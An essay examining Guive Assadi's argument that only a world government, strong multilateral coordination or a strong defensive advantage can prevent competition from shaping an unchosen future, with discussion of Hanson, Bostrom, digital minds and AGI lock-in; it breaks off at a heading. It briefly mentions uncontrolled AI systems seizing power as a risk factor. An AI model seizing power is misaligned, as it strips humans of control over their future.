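# World government, multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage: three ways to solve global collective action problems

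## Futures that competition produces and nobody chose

A collective action problem is a situation in which each member of a group gains by doing something that leaves the whole group worse off if everyone does it. The usual example is a shared pasture. Suppose 100 herders graze their animals on it, and one of them is thinking of adding a cow. The cow is worth 1 unit to him, but it eats grass that the other animals would have eaten, which does 1.5 units of damage spread evenly over the 100 herders. His share of the damage is 0.015, so he gains 0.985 by buying the cow. The other herders have the same incentive. Once all 100 have bought a cow, each has gained 1 unit and lost 1.5, so everyone is half a unit poorer than before.

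Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the example famous. Hardin put the herdsman's gain at nearly +1 and his share of the damage at a fraction of −1. If the total damage were exactly 1, the group would break even, so the example above uses a larger figure. The trap exists whenever the damage from one more animal is greater than its worth to the owner but smaller than that worth multiplied by the number of herders. Here the range is between 1 and 100, and a larger group widens it. One herder's restraint doesn't help much. If he alone refuses to add a cow while the other 99 go ahead, he loses 1.485 units, while each of his neighbours loses about half a unit.

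A village council can usually stop overgrazing by fining whoever does it, which makes the extra cow unprofitable and leaves all the herders better off. States have no council above them, so a state that wants to stop overfishing an ocean or racing to build a weapon has to persuade the others to stop too, because it cannot compel them. Restraint can also be more dangerous at this scale. A herder who holds back is poorer than his neighbours but survives, whereas a people that gives up a practice that increases its population or military strength may not. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the pressure from a group with an advantage eventually reaches all the others, who either adopt the same practice or lose their resources to the fitter group.

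### What counts as an evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He thinks only a world government, strong coordination without one, or a defensive advantage large enough to let actors ignore their rivals could prevent such a future.

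The definition depends on the preferences of those who hold power before the competitive process starts. Assadi explains why in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview about the paper. Many things work better when the people involved like them the way they are, so whoever lives at the end of the process will probably find the result reasonable. If their approval were enough, almost any outcome would count as chosen.

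An evolutionary future can be a good one. Assadi's definition requires only that the world differ, persistently and significantly, from what the dominant actors would have made of it had they been able to decide. This doesn't quite match what he says in the interview, which is that he mostly cares about whether anyone was in a position to choose at all. If competition happened to produce what people would have chosen anyway, the outcome would very nearly be an evolutionary future by that standard, even though it wouldn't meet the definition.

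Assadi's definition of uncontrolled competition excludes several similar cases. He counts a bargain among the dominant actors as chosen even if it satisfies none of them, provided it lies within the range of deals they might have accepted beforehand. He also counts competition that people set up on purpose, such as politicians competing for votes and firms competing for customers in societies that wanted elections and markets. Extinction is harder to classify, because nuclear arsenals persist due to a collective action problem, but a definition broad enough to include nuclear war would include nearly every other catastrophe. Assadi therefore asks how likely uncontrolled competition is on the assumption that humanity does not die out soon. He leaves open whether anyone could know enough about the distant results of present actions to choose a future in any serious sense, which may be the bigger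 obstacle.

### The rise of agriculture

Assadi's historical case is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger than foraging bands. When growing populations led the two to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone in the world was a farmer. Each community had made its own sensible decisions about the next field or valley. Nobody chose the overall result, and nobody could have, since Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across a continent.

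Early farmers also seem to have lived worse than the foragers they replaced. Assadi writes that they were more malnourished and more diseased, citing Clark Spencer Larsen's 1995 review of the biological changes that came with agriculture and Patricia Lambert's 2009 review of health and fitness as it spread. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects to calling it a mistake because nobody chose it.

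The case contains two claims, supported by different kinds of evidence. The first is that farmers displaced foragers rather than teaching them to farm. Genetics can help test this because farming would have spread farmers' genes only if the farmers themselves moved. Assadi relies on a 1991 paper by Robert Sokal and colleagues, which presented genetic evidence that farming spread through Europe by "demic diffusion", the movement of farming people. In the interview, Assadi adds that some people think newer work on ancient DNA has tended to support this, and he calls displacement "at least a plausible interpretation" of such results. The European evidence also doesn't settle what happened in other regions, where local foragers may have taken up crops under less pressure.

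The other claim is that people would have refused the change if they could. The evidence for this comes mostly from skeletons, which are an indirect guide to health. An infection that kills within a week leaves no mark on bone, so a scarred skeleton may belong to someone hardy enough to live with a disease for years, and a clean one to someone who died of it at once. Even perfect medical records would not show what people wanted, and as Assadi says, there are no memoirs from the period. The foragers may also have lost less than is supposed, since the economist Robin Hanson, whose argument comes up next, holds that they too lived near subsistence for ages. The case for displacement is therefore stronger than the case for refusal. The evidence is enough to show that competition can remake human life without anyone's decision, but not quite enough to show that the first farmers' neighbours would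 have voted against it.

### Why the present may be an exception

The obvious objection is that the modern world does not look like this. Most people live far above subsistence, and countries routinely put themselves at a disadvantage. In Assadi's example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it would reduce the harm from pollution. Constitutions and religions still reflect decisions that a few people made centuries ago, and it is hard to believe that all of those decisions were competitively optimal.

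Hanson thinks that this freedom is real and that it will end. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that wealth per head has been rising only because income has grown faster than population. Income cannot do this forever. If it doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to make things from. Assadi is more persuaded by another argument for the same conclusion, which he associates with the engineer Eric Drexler. The laws of nature are fixed, so most kinds of task probably have a best method, and technical progress has to slow as people get close to it.

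The other half of the argument concerns population. People in rich countries have fewer children, but Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites that have kept growing much faster than their neighbours. Even a group that makes up one person in a thousand will be half the population in about 250 years if it doubles every 25 years while everyone else holds steady. Hanson concludes that unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will in the long run outgrow the economy and bring income per person back down to near subsistence. He calls the period before then the "dream time", when people can hold beliefs and values that do nothing for their survival. Assadi contrasts a subsistence fisherman, who cannot stay wrong for long about where the fish are, with a rich person, whose opinions about a distant rebellion have almost no effect on how he fares.

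Assadi also thinks the present is unusual because technology changes too quickly for selection to run its course. Military and other institutional practices that are advantageous at one level of technology have barely begun to spread before technology changes and different practices become advantageous. If technical change slowed or stopped, the advantageous practices would have time to crowd out the rest, and nothing would then upset the result.

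Arguments of this kind have a poor record. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a blog post by a historian of Rome, explains what was wrong with the original. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that general poverty was inevitable because population grows exponentially and resources only linearly. The historian accepts the logic but rejects the premises. Malthus was writing at the start of the demographic transition, when deaths fall before births do and population grows rapidly. He assumed this growth was permanent, but every society that has gone through the transition has done so only once. World population should now peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people. Even before industrialization, population grew so slowly that new techniques or trade often arrived well before a society reached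 its limits. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted imminent disaster in the twentieth century, was wrong, and Assadi says that applying this thinking to the modern world has done great harm, including China's one-child policy.

It is less clear how much this counts against Hanson, because his claim is about the very long run and he made it with the demographic transition in mind. Low fertility among the rich is the sort of unadaptive behaviour that he says a dream time allows. The long timescale makes his argument hard to refute with the events of a single century, which protects it but is also a weakness. The real test is whether high-fertility groups keep their birth rates high and their children in the group. Assadi regards the question as open, and recommends a research note in which Kevin Kuruc and colleagues dispute that inherited fertility must eventually make population grow again.

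Hanson has since come to worry about something like the reverse. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with the podcaster Ivan, he says that humanity has broken the process by which cultures adapt. By his account, the world of 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures living close to the edge of survival, and one that adopted a harmful custom was soon absorbed by its neighbours. Nation-building cut the number to one or two hundred, and elites everywhere have since merged into something close to a single culture. With so few cultures left, and with wealth cushioning their errors, harmful customs no longer die out, and Hanson sees falling fertility as one symptom. If he is right, a lack of competition is now moving the world toward a future that no one chose. Assadi's term does not cover this case, since he ties it to competition, but Hanson's account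 suggests that people do not necessarily gain control over the future when selection weakens.

### Digital minds

Falling birth rates matter less if the future population consists largely of digital minds, minds that run as software. These might be scanned copies of human brains, which Hanson calls "ems" (for emulations), or AI systems built from scratch that amount to minds in some relevant sense. Nobody knows whether either will do most of the world's work, and Assadi presents the scenario as highly speculative. He uses it because it would remove most of what slows human evolution. A program can copy itself in far less time than it takes to raise a child, and its owner can edit it directly.

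Firms that need workers would copy the minds that do the job best. Some copies would differ slightly, by accident or because someone had altered them, and firms would make more copies of the more productive variants. After many rounds, the typical mind might have more focus than its ancestors, more joy in its work or more fear of falling short. It might also have lost traits that did not make it more productive, which Assadi compares to the feet that the ancestors of whales once had. In the interview he says such minds could lose interest in music, and Bostrom has raised the extreme possibility that they would lose conscious experience altogether if it gave no advantage in economic competition. Selection could also favor traits other than productivity. A strong wish to copy oneself would spread, and so might a talent for cyberattacks.

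Copying digital workers also revives the population part of Hanson's argument, without relying on high-fertility groups such as the Hutterites. A few owners could keep making copies until each worker earned barely enough to cover its running costs, even if the rest of the world objected.

In this scenario, unlike the farming case, competition changes the values of the world's inhabitants. If a practice spreads because it gives an advantage, the inhabitants can in principle give it up later, if they ever manage to coordinate. But if their values have changed too, they will make that choice using the values that competition gave them. Assadi sees a similar danger in space colonization, where those who care only about spreading could come to outnumber the rest. He also notes that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI able to do almost all human work more cheaply or better than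 people, could instead help keep values stable. Such AI would not have to age or die, and if its goals drifted, its owners might be able to reset it to an earlier state. A society that relied on it could perhaps keep its values the same for as long as it liked.

### How bad would it be?

Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that an evolutionary future would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Value erosion would be the second kind, because people or their successors would survive but competition would have eliminated most of the value the future could have had.

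Assadi argues that a world shaped by selection is likely to miss the best outcomes by a wide margin, even if it is quite pleasant. Being good and being competitively successful are separate properties, and it would be odd if they lined up perfectly. The best possible future could also be many times better than a merely good one, if only because it could contain vastly more people. Whether missing it counts as a catastrophe depends on the standard used. If futures are judged against the best attainable one, and that is worth a hundred times as much as a comfortable one, then a comfortable unchosen future loses 99 per cent of the possible value and is a catastrophe, even if nobody living in it has reason to complain. Readers who find that conclusion absurd will probably reject the standard. Others accept it, including the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), who argues in *Better Futures*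 that avoiding near-term catastrophe is not enough because the future could still fall far short of what is possible. Assadi himself claims only that value erosion may plausibly be an existential risk, and he points out that the present world is largely the product of evolutionary processes and contains much that is good.

Hanson is more optimistic about where competition leads. He writes that our distant descendants will live near subsistence and be "basically happy", better adapted to their world than we are to ours and free of our more harmful delusions. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one such world in detail, an economy of emulated minds. The economist Bryan Caplan and the blogger Scott Alexander published replies that year, and Assadi cites the exchange as an example of how futurist writers disagree about the quality of life in an evolutionary future.

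It is hard to judge whether such a future would be good, partly because competition could select for happiness. If contented workers produce more, there will be more contented workers, and one can take that as good news or as a reason to distrust their contentment. The answer also depends on whether ems (emulated human minds) feel anything. A world of busy, satisfied ems may be worth having even if no one today would have chosen it. But if selection had removed consciousness, the same economy could continue without being good or bad for anyone in it.

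## The argument that one of three conditions is needed

Assadi sets out his argument as a flowchart with three questions. The first is whether there is a world government, meaning one authority with a monopoly of legitimate force over all of civilization. Such a government can ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but that people do not want. If there is none, the second question is whether there is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate actors reliably stop such practices with no authority above them. If not, the third is whether there is a strong defensive advantage, so that protecting what one holds requires far fewer resources than seizing it. If the answer to all three is no, Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable.

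A world government and multilateral coordination would both solve the collective action problem, whereas a strong defensive advantage would remove it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi gives the example of a world of five nation states that have no practical way to attack one another, so each can largely ignore what the others do.

Meeting one of the three conditions makes collective choice possible but does not guarantee it. A world government might ignore the long run, or be too corrupt to enforce its own rules. The podcast's host pointed out that competition can also reappear inside the government meant to stop it, or inside the council of states that polices an agreement. He was drawing on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and saw that agreeing to monitor one another leaves a similar problem, because someone then has to make sure the monitoring happens.

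Defence can also fail when actors compete for resources that nobody owns yet. Suppose that violence is impossible and whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever. Everyone's holdings are safe, but the actors most obsessed with grabbing stars may still end up with most of them. Assadi accepts this, and says the outcome depends on how much the obsession affects the number of stars an actor gets. His third condition therefore has to require both that actors are safe from attack and that they can live as they like without losing their share of what is still unowned.

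### Why three absences would be enough

Assadi describes the logic with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's term "INUS condition", which means an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), Mackie gives the example of a short circuit that experts conclude caused a house fire. The short circuit could not have caused the fire alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. A fire could have started without a short circuit, for example if someone had knocked over an oil stove. But the other circumstances present would not have started a fire without the short circuit.

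In Assadi's argument, the absence of a world government corresponds to the short circuit. It doesn't produce an evolutionary future by itself, because treaties or impregnable borders might still prevent one. It is a necessary part of the combination, because if a world government existed, the lack of the other two conditions would no longer guarantee an evolutionary future. The combination itself is unnecessary, because an evolutionary future could also arrive under a world government that did nothing to stop it. The same reasoning applies to the absence of coordination and the absence of a defensive advantage.

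Assadi doesn't prove that the absence of all three conditions is sufficient for an evolutionary future, and this part of the definition is disputable. He says he doesn't see how anyone could avoid such a future without at least one of them, and he presents what follows as a consequence for those who agree.

### A lower bound on the probability

Anyone who does agree can turn the flowchart into a calculation:

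P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 0.7 chance that no world government forms, a 0.6 chance that coordination then fails as well, and a 0.5 chance that defence has no strong advantage if both are missing. The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21 per cent.

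This is only a lower bound because it leaves out evolutionary futures that occur in the other 79 per cent of cases, where at least one of the conditions holds. If competition escaped control in 30 per cent of those cases, the total would rise by 0.237 to about 0.45, more than twice the bound.

The bound also depends on Assadi's disputed premise that the absence of all three conditions is sufficient for an evolutionary future. If such a future is only 80 per cent likely when all three are absent, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168. A reader who doubts the premise can keep the calculation and multiply by this probability as a fourth factor.

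Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions have failed, because the conditions are not independent. World government and multilateral coordination exclude each other by definition, since multilateral coordination has no authority above it. In the example, coordination is certainly absent in the 30 per cent of cases with a world government and has a 60 per cent chance of being absent in the rest, so the overall chance that it is absent is 0.72. Using 0.72 in place of 0.6 would raise the result to about 0.25, which is too high to be a valid lower bound. Defence is also connected to the other two conditions. A strong defensive advantage makes world conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. But distrust deep enough to prevent a world government would probably make treaties fail too.

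These figures assume that humanity survives and stays in control. To correct for this, Assadi multiplies the result by one minus the probability that humanity goes extinct, or that uncontrolled AI systems seize power, before an evolutionary future can take place. If that probability is 10 per cent, 0.21 becomes 0.189. The correction works only if the other probabilities describe worlds in which humanity survives, and those worlds may not be typical. If states that fail to coordinate are more likely to destroy themselves, coordination will be more common among the surviving worlds, and the bound should be lower.

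Assadi roughly estimates the bound at one in ten. His host had expected a higher number, and Assadi replied that people who see an evolutionary future as the default probably expect a world government to fail at the task even if it forms, a possibility the bound does not count. He calls the multiplication "kind of goofy" and says anyone who does it should specify that the outcome is irreversible. Otherwise the figure would include cases in which humanity loses control for a few centuries and then recovers it.

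The calculation is meant to show that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a lot of confidence that at least one of the three conditions will be met, but less confidence in each condition than one might think. Somebody who considers each condition 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Whether 80 per cent is reasonable for all three is an open question, since these events have no precedent on a global scale.

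### Singletons and confederations

The flowchart grew out of a short note by Bostrom, but his categories do not match Assadi's. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the single decision-making agency at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and must have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

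A democratic world republic could meet this definition, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could overpower. But Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those cultures and their shared values would together count as one. So might a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow such a code and can check that others do too, outsiders gain by adopting it, and it could spread to everyone. If it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, there would be a singleton without a government. Bostrom does not mention treaties, but a treaty system with the same powers would presumably qualify.

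The concept therefore overlaps with Assadi's first two conditions but matches neither. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and both a world state and a very strong agreement among separate states could do this. A weaker agreement might satisfy Assadi's condition without being a singleton, for instance if it reliably stopped the few practices that drive competition but did not cover taxation or territory. A government of the whole Earth is also not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations are within reach. Assadi avoids part of this difficulty by requiring a world government to cover all of human civilization, including any part of it in space.

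The third condition, strong defensive advantage, also has a counterpart in Bostrom's note, although it looks like Assadi's addition. Bostrom writes that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. One could equally describe that universe as a single civilization's territory divided into pieces that nobody can attack, which is an extreme defensive advantage.

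Assadi gives the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, as a borderline case. He uses the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a territory, so that others may use force only as far as the state permits. Assadi can't tell whether the early United States was one state or many by this definition. If the whole world formed a similar confederation, it would be equally unclear whether to call it a world government or strong multilateral coordination.

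This ambiguity does not affect the bound. In the example above, the chance of having neither a world government nor coordination was 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Suppose worldwide confederations have a probability of 0.07 and are reclassified from coordination to world government. The chance of no world government falls to 0.63, and the chance of no coordination, given no world government, rises to two thirds, so the product is still 0.42. It does matter whether an arrangement is strong enough to control competition. A confederation that cannot make its members obey should be counted as neither world government nor coordination.

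Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In the invented figures, the chance of a world government or coordination is 58 per cent, which roughly matches his view.

### Whether there is a fourth way

The list of three conditions is complete only if nothing else could keep competition from deciding the future. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gives a different list of restraints on what he calls multipolar traps, in which competitors sacrifice some other value for an advantage until everyone has lost that value. The list includes coordination, but also excess resources, which let people survive without competing as hard as they can, and physical limits on what competitors can do. Alexander expects technology to weaken all of them.

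Selection can have large effects over long periods, even though excess resources and physical limits might make it slow. Assadi thinks it is too slow to matter now, but a practice that gains only 0.01 per cent a year on its rivals will go from one-millionth of the world to half of it in about 138,000 years. That is far longer than recorded history but short compared with the future Assadi has in mind. Unless the advantage vanishes or keeps changing direction, slow selection only delays these effects. The delay could still be valuable, since it gives people more time to build a world government, reach an agreement or develop better defences.

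Alexander may also have overestimated how ruthlessly people compete. Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that he seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that assuming even 95 per cent would make his conclusions less bleak. A little goodwill probably helps people keep agreements. Without an agreement, however, generous actors lose out by holding back while others take the gains, so selection works against them. If everyone were generous enough to hold back unprompted, the world would be close to Bostrom's singleton of shared values, so this case would not need a fourth category.

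Durable institutions are a more serious candidate for an alternative to the three conditions. John Adams, later the second US president, wrote in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and Assadi calls the remark prophetic. Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) starts from the view that present actions can, at least in principle, have predictable and lasting effects on the long-run future. But an institution that puts its members at a disadvantage needs some protection to last. If it also binds all their competitors, it is a world government or a form of multilateral coordination. If nobody can exploit the disadvantage, its members have a strong defensive advantage.

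The remaining possibility is that several ways of running a society are equally competitive, in which case an early choice among them could last indefinitely without protection. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, and once a country has settled on one side, nobody gains by switching. If enough of what people care about is like this, humanity could choose much of its future while competition determined the rest. This seems to me the best case for a fourth solution, though it wouldn't help preserve values that make a society less competitive.

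Competition might also happen to favour what people value. Assadi's definition excludes a world that people would have chosen anyway, so if such a world arose without any of the three conditions, it would be a counterexample to his premise. Competition is unlikely to match people's values perfectly, but a partial match is more plausible. Together with the possibility of costless institutions, this is a good reason to set the extra factor in the calculation somewhat below one.

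### How long a condition must last

A condition that holds only temporarily may not achieve much. Assadi imagines a world government that rules for a million years and then breaks up into competing states. That is a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. Even a million years would be very hard to reach. A government with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century has almost no chance of lasting that long. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about 0.007 per cent a century.

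A temporary condition could be enough if people used it to bring about a more lasting one. For example, a world government might divide up space so that every region was easy to defend. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) describes a point after which deliberate choice shapes which new social forces emerge, and does so strongly enough to keep its influence, perhaps permanently. A short period of uncontrolled competition can also cause lasting failure if it changes what people value.

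Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D argue that to get past that point, those with power must understand how new forces arise, care about the distant future and be able to coordinate. They think the world is far short on all three. Assadi's flowchart covers only coordination and the ways of doing without it, and he leaves open whether anyone could know enough. A world government might plan very carefully and still produce a world it never wanted. That would not be an evolutionary future, because the cause would be ignorance rather than competition, but humanity would not have chosen it either. Someone who puts the probability of an evolutionary future at 30 per cent therefore doesn't have to believe there is a 70 per cent chance that humanity chooses its future.

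Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on Assadi's paper, raised a problem that would remain even if humanity had the knowledge and a perfectly stable government. The same challenges arise whenever civilizations from different planets meet. A civilization that had stopped competing internally might meet one that never had, with no government over both and no agreement between them. Assadi sets the issue aside to limit the scope of his paper, though he says he does not consider it unimportant.

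## How a world government would stop the competition, and what it would risk

A world government would stop an unwanted practice much as a state stops smuggling. It would forbid the practice, search for people who continued it, and punish them by more than they stood to gain. Its monopoly on force would make this possible, since nobody could defy an authority with the only effective army. As Assadi notes, such an authority could also compel behaviour that would otherwise be a handicap. For example, it could make every laboratory pay for precautions that a careless rival would skip.

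To deter an offender, the punishment has to outweigh the gain after allowing for the chance of escape. Suppose a forbidden practice is worth 10 million dollars to a firm, and inspectors catch one offender in five. If the fine is 40 million, the firm would pay 8 million on average, so it still profits from breaking the rule. The fine must exceed 50 million. If the firm owns less than that, no fine will work, and the government has to catch more offenders or find another penalty, such as imprisoning the owners.

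Some practices would help the offender escape punishment. If a province secretly built a weapon that could defeat the world government's forces, the government could not punish it, however harsh the law. Inspectors would have to find the weapon while the province was still developing it, so they would need to monitor laboratories and factories instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

Offenders who multiply are harder still to stop, because even if a ban deters most people, the few who ignore it can outgrow everyone else. Suppose hidden computing centres run illegally altered digital minds, and each centre earns enough to open a second one within a year. If inspectors close 40 per cent of the centres each year before they can expand, the other 60 per cent double, so the total grows by 20 per cent a year. After 38 years there are a thousand times as many centres. To hold the number steady,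 inspectors have to close half the centres each year, and if the centres doubled every month, they would have to close half every month.

Competition for things that nobody owns yet, such as distant stars, needs a different remedy. A world government could auction the stars, give everyone an equal share or leave some of them empty, so that speed no longer decided who got them. It would have to set the rules before ships left, because taking a star back from people who had settled there would be much harder. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states to claim sovereignty over celestial bodies, but there is no authority above the signatories to enforce it.

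### Changing what selection rewards

Prohibition is a crude way to control a process that works through small differences in growth. Bostrom proposes a more general approach in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which describes two ways competition could remove what people value while the economy kept growing. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized outside modules until no conscious mind is left. In the other, conscious minds may survive but give up humour, love, art and play, because time spent on them earns no income. These activities may be useful today as a way of showing off one's talents, but future minds might have more efficient ways to prove what they can do.

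Bostrom calls agents that still have these things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He proposes changing the fitness function, the rule that determines how fast each kind of agent multiplies or gains resources. A singleton could forbid the creation of agents that aren't eudaemonic, or tax them and subsidize those that are.

The tax could be small. Suppose agents who spend part of their time on music and friendship increase their wealth by 2 per cent a year, while agents who only work increase theirs by 3 per cent. If each group starts with half of the world's wealth, the music lovers own less than 1 per cent of it after 500 years. A yearly tax of 1 per cent on the wealth of the pure workers would cut their growth to just under 2 per cent and stop the music lovers' share from shrinking, even if the government threw the money away.

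A single country could not do this, because the pure workers would move abroad, grow at 3 per cent there and eventually overwhelm the country that tried to hold them back. Bostrom therefore concludes that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could save the eudaemonic agents. The policy also has to begin early, while the people who would pay the tax are still too weak to refuse it.

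A world government would have to define what it is protecting, and this is the scheme's weak point. Officials can't see whether a mind enjoys music, so they would have to reward something they can measure, such as hours spent listening. Selection would then favour minds that left the music on while they worked. Consciousness would be even harder to reward, because there is no agreed test for it. Banning particular alterations to minds may be easier than rewarding flourishing, but the government would have to identify each harmful alteration before somebody profited from it.

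### How much power would be enough

Most advocates of world government have wanted something very different from a government that taxes ways of thinking. The proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) range from a full state to something close to an arms-control agency. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law who would prefer not to have a world government, says it would need at least compulsory third-party dispute settlement, disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature that can enforce its laws, and some central leadership. In 1946, Albert Einstein proposed a more limited world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons.

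The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who believes a world state is inevitable, describes a fairly loose one. It would put organized violence under collective control but could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. Countries could keep their own armies, provided there was a procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. No single leader would need the final word.

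Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, argued in the 1990s that nuclear weapons have left states as vulnerable to one another as individuals are without a government. But he rejects a top-down world state as impractical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants a "negarchic" order, a federal republic of sorts whose members restrain one another through mutual obligations, with no ruler above them who could become a despot. Part of his plan comes from the writer Jonathan Schell, according to *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* (Pavković, 2015). All states would give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them quickly, under inspection. If one state cheated, it would gain nothing because the others would rearm.

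An arrangement like this might be enough to prevent nuclear war, but it would not prevent an evolutionary future, because firms could go on copying and altering digital minds even if a nuclear ban worked perfectly. To prevent that future, a limited authority would need power over whatever drives selection, which could include copying minds, editing their values and settling new territory. Although the constitution would limit the authority to listed powers, those powers would cover most of what we would call the economy and the family in a world populated largely by digital minds.

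The list would also have to change as technology did, so somebody would need the power to extend it. If every member must agree, a member that leads in a dangerous new practice will block the extension. If the authority can extend the list itself, its limits depend on its own restraint. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes dividing ultimate authority vertically, so that the world level makes the final decisions on some matters and can enforce them, while states make the final decisions on others. This makes it harder for one body to take all the power, but it doesn't settle who decides when people disagree about which level should govern a new technology.

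### Competition inside the government and beyond its reach

The people who carry a world government's weapons and do its inspections would have interests of their own. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected a world government to pursue its own organizational interests at the expense of the states beneath it, as domestic governments do. The competition it was meant to end could also return among its branches. If it promotes the governors whose provinces grow fastest, a governor who overlooks a few illegal computing centres will rise above one who closes them.

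Elections could have the same effect. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss what happens to the rule of one person, one vote when voters can copy themselves. Whoever copies fastest gains the most votes, so control of the government passes to those it needs to restrain. A world democracy with digital citizens would have to limit copying or allocate votes in some other way.

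Distance creates a different problem by delaying enforcement. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, a delay a government could manage, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than 4 light years away. Suppose a settlement 10 light years from the capital starts a forbidden practice that doubles in scale every two years. The news takes ten years to reach the capital and the order to stop takes another ten to return, by which time the practice is about a thousand times larger, and police ships would arrive even later than the order.

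The only workable way to enforce rules across interstellar distances seems to be to send enforcers with the settlers. They would have to act on their own judgement for decades or millennia and still hold the goals the government had when they left. Human officials could hardly manage this, since they would marry into the settlement, grow old and hand over to people born there. Enforcement therefore depends on an institution keeping its goals unchanged for a very long time, which a government on Earth would also have to do for its decisions to last.

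### Keeping the same goals for a million years

Until recently, the case that this is possible was thin. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that the 21st century may be the most important in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that his discussion of societies stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". He had no detailed technical report to support it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

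*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the detailed argument in three claims, all of which assume that someone has built AGI. First, people could store a very detailed statement of their values without losing any of it. Second, with enough investment, they could build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully until some outside force stopped them. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and armed it to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

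Storage is the easiest part, because computers can correct errors in digital information. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping before the next check. If the computer always restores the majority value, it gets a bit wrong only when at least two copies flip between checks, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the chance of an error falls to about one in a hundred million. More copies and more frequent checks can make the risk as small as anyone likes.

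This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Voting among the copies would not reveal a flaw that they all shared from the beginning. The second claim, about faithful pursuit, is therefore much less secure than the first, because it requires the builders to give AGI the goals they intended, and a mistake at that stage would last as long as everything else. The system would also face cases that its founders never imagined. One possible remedy is to store emulations of the founders and consult a fresh copy in each hard case. But founders who wake up in an utterly strange world, knowing only what the AGI tells them about it, may give answers that have little to do with what they would have wanted on reflection.

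Hanson's *The Age of Em* suggests another doubt. He assumes that emulated minds become less flexible with experience, much as old software becomes harder to modify, and eventually have to retire. Their owners could restart a mind from an earlier copy, but it would lose everything it had learned since. An institution in a changing world also has to choose how much learning to keep, and each lesson it keeps could make its goals drift. This matters less if technology eventually stops changing, as Assadi thinks it may.

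Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone will do it. Riedel's definition of lock-in in *What is lock-in?* makes the connection with world government explicit, since an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats AGI-run institutions as one of several ways that decisions made this century could have lasting effects.

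The argument removes one obstacle to a world government that permanently controls competition. It also makes every objection to such a government more serious, because the same techniques would preserve a bad one. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

### Despotism and civil war

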